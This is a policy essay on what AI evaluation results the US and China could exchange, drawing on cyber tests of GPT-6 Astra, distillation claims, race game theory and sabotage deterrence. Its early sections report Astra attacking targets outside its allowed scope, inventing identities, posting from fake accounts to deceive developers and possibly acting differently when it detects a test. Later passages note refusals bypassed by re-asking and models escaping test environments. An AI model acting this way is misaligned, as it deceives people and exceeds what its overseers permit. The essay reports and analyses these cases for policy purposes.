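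Independent testers have confirmed much of this. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, published its own account. According to the system card, the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. ARC Prize and Epoch AI, which run benchmarks of general ability, also published scores. The most sensitive finding may be from the British government's UK AISI, which tested the model in a simulation with the model's cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software other people use, against targets outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

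That finding is about what the model does without permission. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Even after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack. The institute's main reservation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This public finding is close to the kind of warning an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would carry.

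Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the Zero Energy results of 1 December, in which GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 runs that finished and its successor did so in all 12. Twelve out of twelve is compatible with any true success rate above about 74%, so even allowing for the misconfigured router, a rival has little reason to doubt that these models can do such things in a test. In the worked case, the rival would be 98% confident of this.

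### What a government channel could still add

Shared results would most obviously add to a rival's knowledge if they covered unreleased models. Everything above concerns models that OpenAI has already released, and there would be almost no public information about a successor still in training.

Even when a model is about to be released, a private report could give a rival the test results before they are published. UK AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September and dates its post on the supply-chain attacks to 28 September, so it held some version of that result for at least 25 days. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, the British prime minister saw the Zero Energy findings before a speech on the Monday, and the public saw them on the Tuesday. The value of early notice depends on what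 the rival can do with the extra time. A day is enough to call an emergency meeting, and 25 days might be enough to disconnect vulnerable systems or change the plan for a training run.

A government could also pass on results for versions without safeguards. Some of these are already public, since UK AISI switched off the classifiers and OpenAI reports a few biology scores for "helpful-only" versions, which it has trained not to refuse. But outsiders cannot run such a version on tasks they choose. For instance, a ministry could not learn from the system card whether Astra could break into one particular kind of railway signalling system.

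Redacted details lose their value at different speeds. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, their configurations and how the attacks worked, because some systems might still be unpatched. Those details are very useful to an attacker until the makers fix the flaws, but of little use once most users have installed the fix. OpenAI's internal report on its safeguards, which includes information potentially useful to attackers, would probably stay sensitive for longer. OpenAI also withholds the detailed scenarios behind its biological tests from the public, but it has shown them to selected outside experts, so a sender would have to ask who else already has them.

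Results from classified tests could reveal the most. A government might have a model attack a copy of its own military network, and if the attack succeeded, the result would expose the network's weaknesses as well as the model's strength. Warning a rival seems unlikely to require sharing such a result.

An official judgement adds information even when all of the evidence is public. OpenAI sells Astra, so a suspicious analyst in Beijing could read its statements about the model's power as advertising. If the US government said that it believed those statements and was hardening its own systems because of them, the analyst would have better reason to believe them too. Britain has already made its judgement public. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the Zero Energy results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation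 today. American officials can't keep secret what an ally has already published, so they have to check allies' public statements when deciding what to withhold.

Public statements can also suggest that unpublished results exist. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quoted UK AISI as believing that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". An analyst could infer that the institute is withholding results, but the statement is also consistent with its description of the published results as a floor on those capabilities.

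### Buying, copying and stealing

A rival can also learn about a model by using it. Anyone with a paid account can measure general skills such as programming, and a government could open one through an ordinary company. This works much less well for dangerous capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reserved advanced cyber security work for a group of testers at first, with a programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw) under standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

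A rival with a standard subscription would therefore learn mostly about the refusals. It would learn little about the capabilities behind them, which are what a dangerous-capability evaluation measures. A rival might still get further with a stolen Daybreak account or a new way past the safeguards. OpenAI reports that its own searches found more ways past them, which it then took steps to block.

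Distillation, or training on another model's output, collects far more material. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported further claims that developers had shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

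According to Lawfare, Anthropic said earlier in the year that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, which may partly explain why such traffic is hard to spot.

Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported that China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry both denied wrongdoing and defended the practice, so its reply does not settle how much querying of American models took place.

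If the American account is right, some Chinese laboratories hold a better record of how American models behave than any delegation would hand over. But Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reported Anthropic's statement that the attacks on Claude targeted its generally available models, so they would reveal nothing about unreleased ones. What engineers at Moonshot know may also never reach the officials who would receive a test result. The sender has to subtract only what those officials know, which may be much less than what their country's best laboratory knows.

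The American agencies gave away information too, because their advisory let the Chinese companies see which of their methods Washington had detected. It listed which model each company went after and how the company disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Theft is the hardest to account for of the ways a rival could learn about a model. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Security Management reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model whose release it had restricted because of the model's cyber abilities. A rival that stole a model's trained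 parameters could run every test itself, so it would learn almost nothing new from a shared result.

The sender usually doesn't know whether such a theft has happened, so it should discount only by the probability that one has. If there is an even chance that the rival already holds the result, the 9 in the worked case becomes 4.5. That may be too low, because the rival can't be certain that a stolen report is genuine or current, and an official copy would remove the doubt.

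Disclosure laws can make evaluation findings public anyway. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security. If a model is due out next month, withholding the general verdict from a rival keeps it secret for only about a month, though the redacted details can stay secret for longer.

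### Why the sum is different for China

Chinese developers have published fewer results on frontier risks than American ones, so there seems to be less public information to subtract from a Chinese finding. One exception is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2025. It reports tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyber attack, self-replication and deception. No model crossed what the laboratory calls a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had passed its earlier warning level for biological and chemical risk. The study appeared a year before Kimi K3, so it provides little information about China's current models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, also publishes results from its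 own safety benchmark.

On the other hand, many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them without the developer's consent. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 without waiting for the weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, a restriction that disappears once a tester has the weights.

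Testing such models is also cheap. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against about $85 for the Claude models it used for comparison. Safeguards hardly hinder testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. A tester can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, whereas a Chinese tester of Astra has to use the guarded version unless it finds a way past the safeguards.

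If Beijing had sent Washington a cyber score for Kimi K3 in August, American officials would have learned little beyond what they had already measured, though they could have used the score to check Beijing's honesty. A Chinese report would be much more useful if it covered an unreleased model or one available only as a closed service. Reports of containment failures would be more useful still. If a model escaped from a test environment in Hangzhou, its weights would not show it, so no testing in London or Washington could reveal the escape.

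Direct testing also makes the size of the gap public. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber security, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Both the United States and China can read this estimate, so neither reveals much by confirming it.

The estimate covers only cyber security, and for 2026 it rests on two models, with only a few simulated networks behind the 7-month figure. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Using a larger computing budget and the institute's full set of 96 tasks did not change which American models were the closest match. A bigger uncertainty is that the comparison used American models released by February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute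 had seen. UK AISI does not claim to know whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. Kimi K3 has since overtaken GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two Chinese models behind the estimate.

The estimate also compares only released models. American and Chinese laboratories may have better models in training. Each government knows least about the other country's unreleased models, so a shared finding about them would be the most valuable.

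### Whether small additions matter

An opponent of sharing could accept all of this and still object that even a small addition is too much when the lead is only months. A finding that saves the rival's laboratories one month removes a quarter of a four-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month lead. The 0.6 in the worked case is small only compared with a loss of 100, and if the unit is a billion dollars, it is $600 million.

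Pieces of information can also be worth more to the rival together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the rival starts with an estimate of 10%, and each of two independent hints triples the odds of a crossing. The first hint raises the estimate to 25%, which changes nothing because the rival would harden its networks only at 30%. The second raises it to 50%, and the rival hardens them. If two officials had each assessed one hint alone, both would have valued it at zero and approved it. The government can prevent this by keeping a running record of everything it has passed on and judging each new item together with that record.

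For released models, the argument about months is weaker than it looks. A rival that hears a verdict 25 days early gains time only if the verdict changes what its laboratories do. A laboratory that can already read Astra's system card is unlikely to change course because a diplomat confirms the word "critical". The argument is much stronger for a first success by an unreleased model, or for an elicitation method that nobody has described publicly.

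## Estimating how the rival will react to what it learns

A finding that tells the rival something new can help or harm the sender, depending on what the rival does next. The Mythos model prompted banks to repair their systems, but it also showed competing laboratories that such a model was possible, and some of them probably worked harder to build one. A sender can't ensure that it gets only the helpful reaction, but it can estimate which reaction is more likely.

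### Six possible reactions

| Reaction | When it is likely | What it means for the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | The rival learns that the race is close and expects a large prize for finishing first | A faster and less careful race |
| Relaxing | It learns that it is far ahead, or that a capability it feared does not exist yet | Less pressure, though the rival may also neglect real dangers |
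| Copying a research direction | The finding points to a method its laboratories had not tried, and they have the chips and staff to try it | A shorter lead |
| Hardening defences | The finding describes a threat it can afford to block | Usually good, unless the sender hoped to exploit the weakness |
| Adopting a precaution | It expects the same failure in its own models, and the precaution is cheap or the sender adopts it too | The main benefit of most exchanges |
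| Sabotage | It thinks the sender is close to lasting dominance and that an attack would work | An attack on laboratories or data centres, and possibly a wider conflict |

One message can set off several reactions at once. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American model escaped from its test environment. A Chinese ministry might order laboratories to check their own isolation. One of those laboratories might also conclude that American agents have become good enough to escape, and put more money into agents. The sender therefore has to consider who will read the message and what those people control.

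Hardening is the easiest reaction to predict, because a state gains from better defences whatever its rival does. It is harder to get a state to take precautions that slow its own AI work. A report from the American research institute RAND models the choice to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risk. A frightening finding can raise both. A government that learns that a model can take over a company network unaided has more reason both to be careful with such models and to want one.

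How readers react to evaluation results seems to depend a good deal on what they already believe. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's. Players who stressed safety leaned towards an entente, even if the United States lost some of its advantage. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which both governments think the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

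Information about a rival may also affect decisions less than one would expect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis simulations from early 2023 in which the players had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI, and the level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. But those players were dealing with a military crisis and had other things to worry about. A government setting next year's research budget may pay closer attention to a test result.

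### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how teams competing to build the first powerful AI could neglect safety. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

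A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety gains them little.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick. For two teams, the three information conditions work out as follows:

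- **Nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own.** Both teams choose s = µ/(2e), or full safety if that exceeds 1.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to 1. Weak teams gamble, and strong teams can afford to be careful.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the other team. It is careful only if it is well ahead.

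Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No knowledge | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but whether private or public knowledge comes second varies. With private knowledge, a disaster requires a weak winner, so both teams have to be weak, whereas with public knowledge the teams only have to be close in skill. Once µ is large, doubling it cuts the risk to a quarter under private knowledge but only to about half under public knowledge, which is why public knowledge looks worse when skill matters a lot. In the last row, where skill matters less and the teams dislike each other less, public knowledge is safer than private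 knowledge.

These are averages over every possible pair of teams, but a sender faces one particular pair. Suppose e = 1, µ = 2, and the stronger team has a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities become public and the other team has 1.3, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the other team has 0.4, the leader chooses full safety and the chance falls to zero. In this race, disclosure greatly increases the risk when the gap is narrow and reduces it somewhat when the gap is wide. We can't tell from the model whether a lead of several months in AI counts as narrow.

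### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. If the two sides' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first side wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

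Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and no longer stands for enmity. The number m is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably a better score leads to victory. A side with a score 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the 2013 version.

As in the earlier results, complete ignorance is at least as safe as knowing one's own capability, and more enmity means more risk. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes when decisiveness (m) is about 6. Openness can therefore be safer even between bitter rivals if luck matters enough, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it was safer only when enmity was low. Two close competitors have little reason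 to cut corners when doing so only slightly improves their chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They use the atomic bomb to show how a race can move from one stage to the other. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Its spending on the project reached 0.4% of national income by 1944.

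Nobody has measured m for AI. The race is fairly decisive if more chips and training steadily produce better models. Regular trends in test scores suggest that they do, although surprises from laboratories with fewer resources are evidence against this. A disclosure can also change what a rival believes about m. News of a first success suggests that more spending will bring results, so the rival sees the race as more decisive even if it learns nothing about the gap.

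A wide gap may reduce risk less than these results suggest. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state lagging in a risky technology refrains from using it until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, because a desperate laggard has less to lose.

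This analysis is more useful for working out why a rival might react badly than for estimating how badly. Neither of the two main race models lets a state choose what to disclose or covers one-sided disclosure. Both also treat a team's capability as fixed, so a team cannot improve by copying what it learns. An actual disclosure would probably be one-sided at first, and copying may be its main harm.

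### Whether a rival would attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

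The argument is that a state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival. They could also attack it, because frontier AI depends on large, visible data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with weak security. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and then to wider hostilities.

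A rival that reasons this way would compare what it would lose by attacking, including through retaliation, with p × d × L. Here p is the chance that the sender is about to gain lasting dominance, d is the chance that an attack would prevent it, and L is what the rival would lose if the sender gained that dominance. Reporting a large jump in capability raises p. Details of a containment failure can raise d, since a saboteur could use them.

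Critics have questioned both p and d. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a short lead could become a very long one if AI systems took over AI research entirely, which they call an "intelligence recursion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the damage, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI cites, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing at a slower pace.

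Analysts also disagree about when an attack would come. MIRI objects that progress towards automated research is gradual, so a state could cross any line its rival drew in small steps, and the rival would struggle to see it happening. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has often worked without precise lines, and that governments can clarify the lines by talking. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues add that a state might not be deterred at all, since it would lose about as much by giving up its programme as by having it destroyed.

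Most of these objections concern whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. A sender deciding what to disclose needs only the narrower claim that a frightened rival might attack, which the objections mostly don't refute. Sabotage that only causes delay could still look worthwhile to a government that needs a few more months. But MIRI also asked why, if states thought this way, nobody was already seeing threats or sabotage beyond export controls. States do not seem to have thought p was very high, at least in 2025.

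A rival's reaction probably depends more on what its leaders believe AI will bring than on any one test score. The newsletter Import AI quotes a RAND paper as finding that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A leader who thinks of AI as a valuable but ordinary technology has little reason to bomb a data centre over it. Trump's statement that "Whoever wins SI wins" may therefore alarm Beijing more than a set of cyber scores would.

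The rival's reaction will depend as much on which capability improved as on how much it improved. A big improvement at breaking into networks is alarming, but the rival can respond by defending its networks. It has no comparable defence against AI systems that design their successors without human direction, and a report of such systems comes close to the line that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. A sender that reports such a result should also say what it will do in response, for instance whether it has stopped the work or would accept inspection.

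It could also reduce the rival's reasons for an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI systems and their supporting industries more resilient, so that reaching AGI second would not look ruinous and an attack would achieve less. That lowers both L and d.

### When the rival knows nothing

A rival can still react with alarm when an alarming result is withheld, because it has to base its plans on a guess. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

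The American "missile gap" is the classic case. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and built more as fast as it could. By 1961, when the United States learned its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

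Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. Their own numbers cast some doubt on this. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so at least 95% of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Perhaps the scare had by then created budgets and factories that nobody wanted to give up. If so, correcting a rival's mistake helps most before the rival has acted on it, and an accurate finding that arrives three years late may change very little.

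Accurate news can also start a race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public and impossible to dispute. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but it then hurried and launched its own four months later. This is the dangerous case in the race models, in which two sides discover that they are close.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and set off sabotage plans, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Analysts can also underestimate a rival. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms, which are harder to spot than new data centres. Arnold worries that when each side fears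 both kinds of error, each will feel pressure to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race itself and see that danger as a reason for more transparency.

In the race models, the safest condition is one in which neither side knows even its own capability. Governments and companies that test their AI systems already know theirs. If they keep their results secret from each other, they are in the middle condition, where each side knows only its own capability and a side that thinks it is weak takes the biggest risks. The useful comparison for a sender is therefore between telling the rival and leaving it with its current guess.

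### Questions to ask about a particular finding

1. Who will read it, and what can they change? An official responsible for network security and the head of a laboratory will use the same result differently.
2. What does the rival currently believe about the gap? A finding that corrects an exaggerated fear is a better candidate for sharing than one that reveals an unexpectedly close race.
3. Does it prove that something is possible, or that a particular investment pays off? If so, could the rival's laboratories act on it with the chips and staff they have?
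4. Can the rival protect itself at a price it would pay even if the sender did nothing? If it can't, the sender may have to offer to take the same precaution.
5. Would a suspicious reader see a step towards lasting dominance? Results on automated AI research need the most care.
6. What will the rival assume if it hears nothing, and what if its spies find the result three months later? Concealment could then look like proof of bad intentions.
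7. Which reaction would make the sender regret the message, and could it still do anything about it by then?

A warning about an escaped model raises fairly few concerns about how the rival will react if it describes only the kind of failure and a working fix. A laboratory in Beijing can then easily check its own systems, and it learns little about the capability gap between the two rivals.

The estimate is very different for a report that an unreleased model has begun to direct most of its own developer's research. The rival may have no defence to adopt, it learns from the result where to invest, and a nervous government might see a bid for dominance. Staying silent is also risky if the rival is likely to find out anyway. In that case the sender should probably decide what limits it will accept on its own work before it sends the report, because a promise to decide later would do little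 to calm a government that thinks it has only months to act.

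## Deciding which testing methods can be passed on

A government that worries about how its rival will react to a result can describe its testing methods instead, which seems to be what Bessent meant by exchanging best practices. Methods contain no scores, so they reveal little about how capable the sender's models are, and most of them are harmless. But some are dual-use, meaning they also help someone make a model more capable or more dangerous. A dual-use method may help a rival's laboratory do something that a score would only show to be possible.

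### How a testing method can help a rival

Elicitation techniques are the clearest case, because techniques that improve a model's performance in a test often improve it elsewhere too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction is valuable in evaluations because it greatly improves performance on many tasks, and developers have since added it to the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

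How much a rival gains from a testing technique depends on whether it works on the rival's own models, and many techniques don't transfer. In *ExploitBench*, a benchmark of Chrome flaws, Lee and Brumley (2026) coached models partway through their attempts. With coaching, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 instead of 16, though technical failures also cut more of its attempts short. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that government institutes found something similar when they tested two unnamed models on public cyber benchmarks. On the easier benchmark, one model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts with a plain prompt, but only 62% or 63% with two more elaborate ones.

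A list of prompts is therefore probably less sensitive than it sounds. A sender should worry more about methods that change the model itself, such as extra training, and about general lessons on where effort is most useful. The long runs behind the Zero Energy results offer one such lesson.

A good test of a dangerous ability can also be used to train a model in that ability. Developers often improve a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding successful attempts, which requires an automatic way to recognise success. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that an evaluation of offensive cyber skills could help train those skills into a model. Lee and Brumley report that developers increasingly use capability benchmarks in this way.

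A test can be more useful for training if it credits partial progress. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, and a model has a 25% chance of completing each step it reaches. It would complete the whole intrusion about once in 1,000 attempts. Over 100 attempts, a test that records only complete success would probably record nothing, so the developer would have nothing to reward. A test that credits each step would record about 25 successes at the first step and six at the second. Evaluators also like step-by-step grading because it shows where a model gets stuck. A sender therefore often has the most reason to hold back the most informative tests.

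That reason no longer applies once a test is public. Lee and Brumley have released their code and test environments, so a government would gain nothing by withholding the material from Beijing. They also point out that defenders can use the same measurements to decide which flaws to repair first.

The content of the tasks can be dangerous. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), effective tests in areas such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks may need detailed questions and answers about how to carry out such attacks. Other tasks contain state secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers may need in-depth knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate the risk AI poses to it. A realistic simulation of a national power grid would reveal parts of the real grid to a rival.

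Sharing tasks can also make a test unreliable. ISED warns that public test sets often end up in the training data of later models, and that developers can generate similar questions from them. A high score then no longer shows how a model would handle new tasks. If Washington gave Beijing private tasks that CAISI uses to test Chinese models, CAISI could no longer rely on later Chinese results on those tasks, even if every task were harmless, and it would lose one of its few independent checks on Chinese progress.

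### Which kinds of cooperation carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues looked at four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could hurt a state:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, when the state would rather keep the improvement to itself.
- It could help the rival more than the state.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology.
- It could give someone an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a concealed way in) in shared software.

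They then judged four areas of technical work against these risks:

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Creates an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
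| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Verification methods are relatively low-risk to share because the parties can restrict the check to properties they have agreed on beforehand. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets its members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Some risk remains, since an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a state that helped design a check might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

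Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a way of setting thresholds. They are the most suitable to share because every party already knows what they contain. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own technology.

Shared infrastructure, meaning computers and software, is riskier to share because it has so many uses. A rival could use shared computing power for harm or tamper with shared code, and a state that builds the infrastructure on its existing systems may have to reveal how those systems work.

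Evaluations are riskier to share than protocols because they can reveal elicitation techniques, training targets and specialist knowledge. Joint testing is a further risk because each side may need privileged access to the other's models or test systems. Bucknall and colleagues still rate the effect of such cooperation on AI progress as minimal to moderate, because dedicated work on improving models contributes far more to progress than testing does.

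These ratings are judgements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. They also differ little. No area scores above moderate on any risk, and evaluations rate only one step worse than verification on three of the four. Bucknall and colleagues say that governments need not avoid evaluations and infrastructure.

Protocols also do well partly because of how they are defined. If two governments write down only what both already know, nothing can leak, but neither learns anything new about the danger. They do gain a shared vocabulary, which could prevent a serious misunderstanding. The evaluations category is too broad to guide a decision, so a sender has to judge each method separately. A test for biased answers needs no secret knowledge, while a test for attacks on a power grid may need a great deal.

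In a January 2025 commentary, RAND similarly suggests that the safer course for the United States may be to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss topics such as risk management and incident reporting, where it could learn from China. At the time, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most technical insights themselves, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

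Both works cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible partly because early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A sender can likewise ask whether a description of a testing method would still help the recipient if it left out the sensitive parts.

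RAND also describes a case in which the United States held back because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had better locks. Better tests could similarly make a developer confident enough to release a model sooner, or an army confident enough to put an unreliable model into a weapon. A sender should weigh that risk against the danger of a rival that tests its models badly.

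Washington and Beijing already have some common ground for protocols. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names models that deceive evaluators and models that break out of test environments. The framework is guidance and does not bind developers. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying the exchange should also cover how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. The two governments could, for instance, agree that a model under test must not be able to reach outside systems, and leave each laboratory to decide how to ensure this, so that neither government would have to describe its own security.

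### What companies and allied governments disclose

AI companies have already had to decide how much to reveal about biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, sorts this information into three tiers. The public can see the research question, the broad method, the main findings, the limitations and a sample question without hazardous details. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, can also see full threat models, detailed methods and an outline of the elicitation. Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets go only to people who need them to guard against the risk, such as the model's developer.

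Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, since these help readers interpret a score, but there was too little consensus to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests that evaluators might publish the hours they spent and general principles, such as the use of tools, and withhold the details. That compromise could work between rivals too. In the invented case of the power company, the sender could say that its testers had worked for three weeks and given the model a command line. The recipient could then interpret the 3 in 10 result much better without being able to reproduce it.

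ISED, writing for a network of government institutes, favours openness by default but wants evaluators to withhold hazardous datasets, techniques for attacking safeguards and a large part of their test sets. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they built and checked it, and might add some invented examples.

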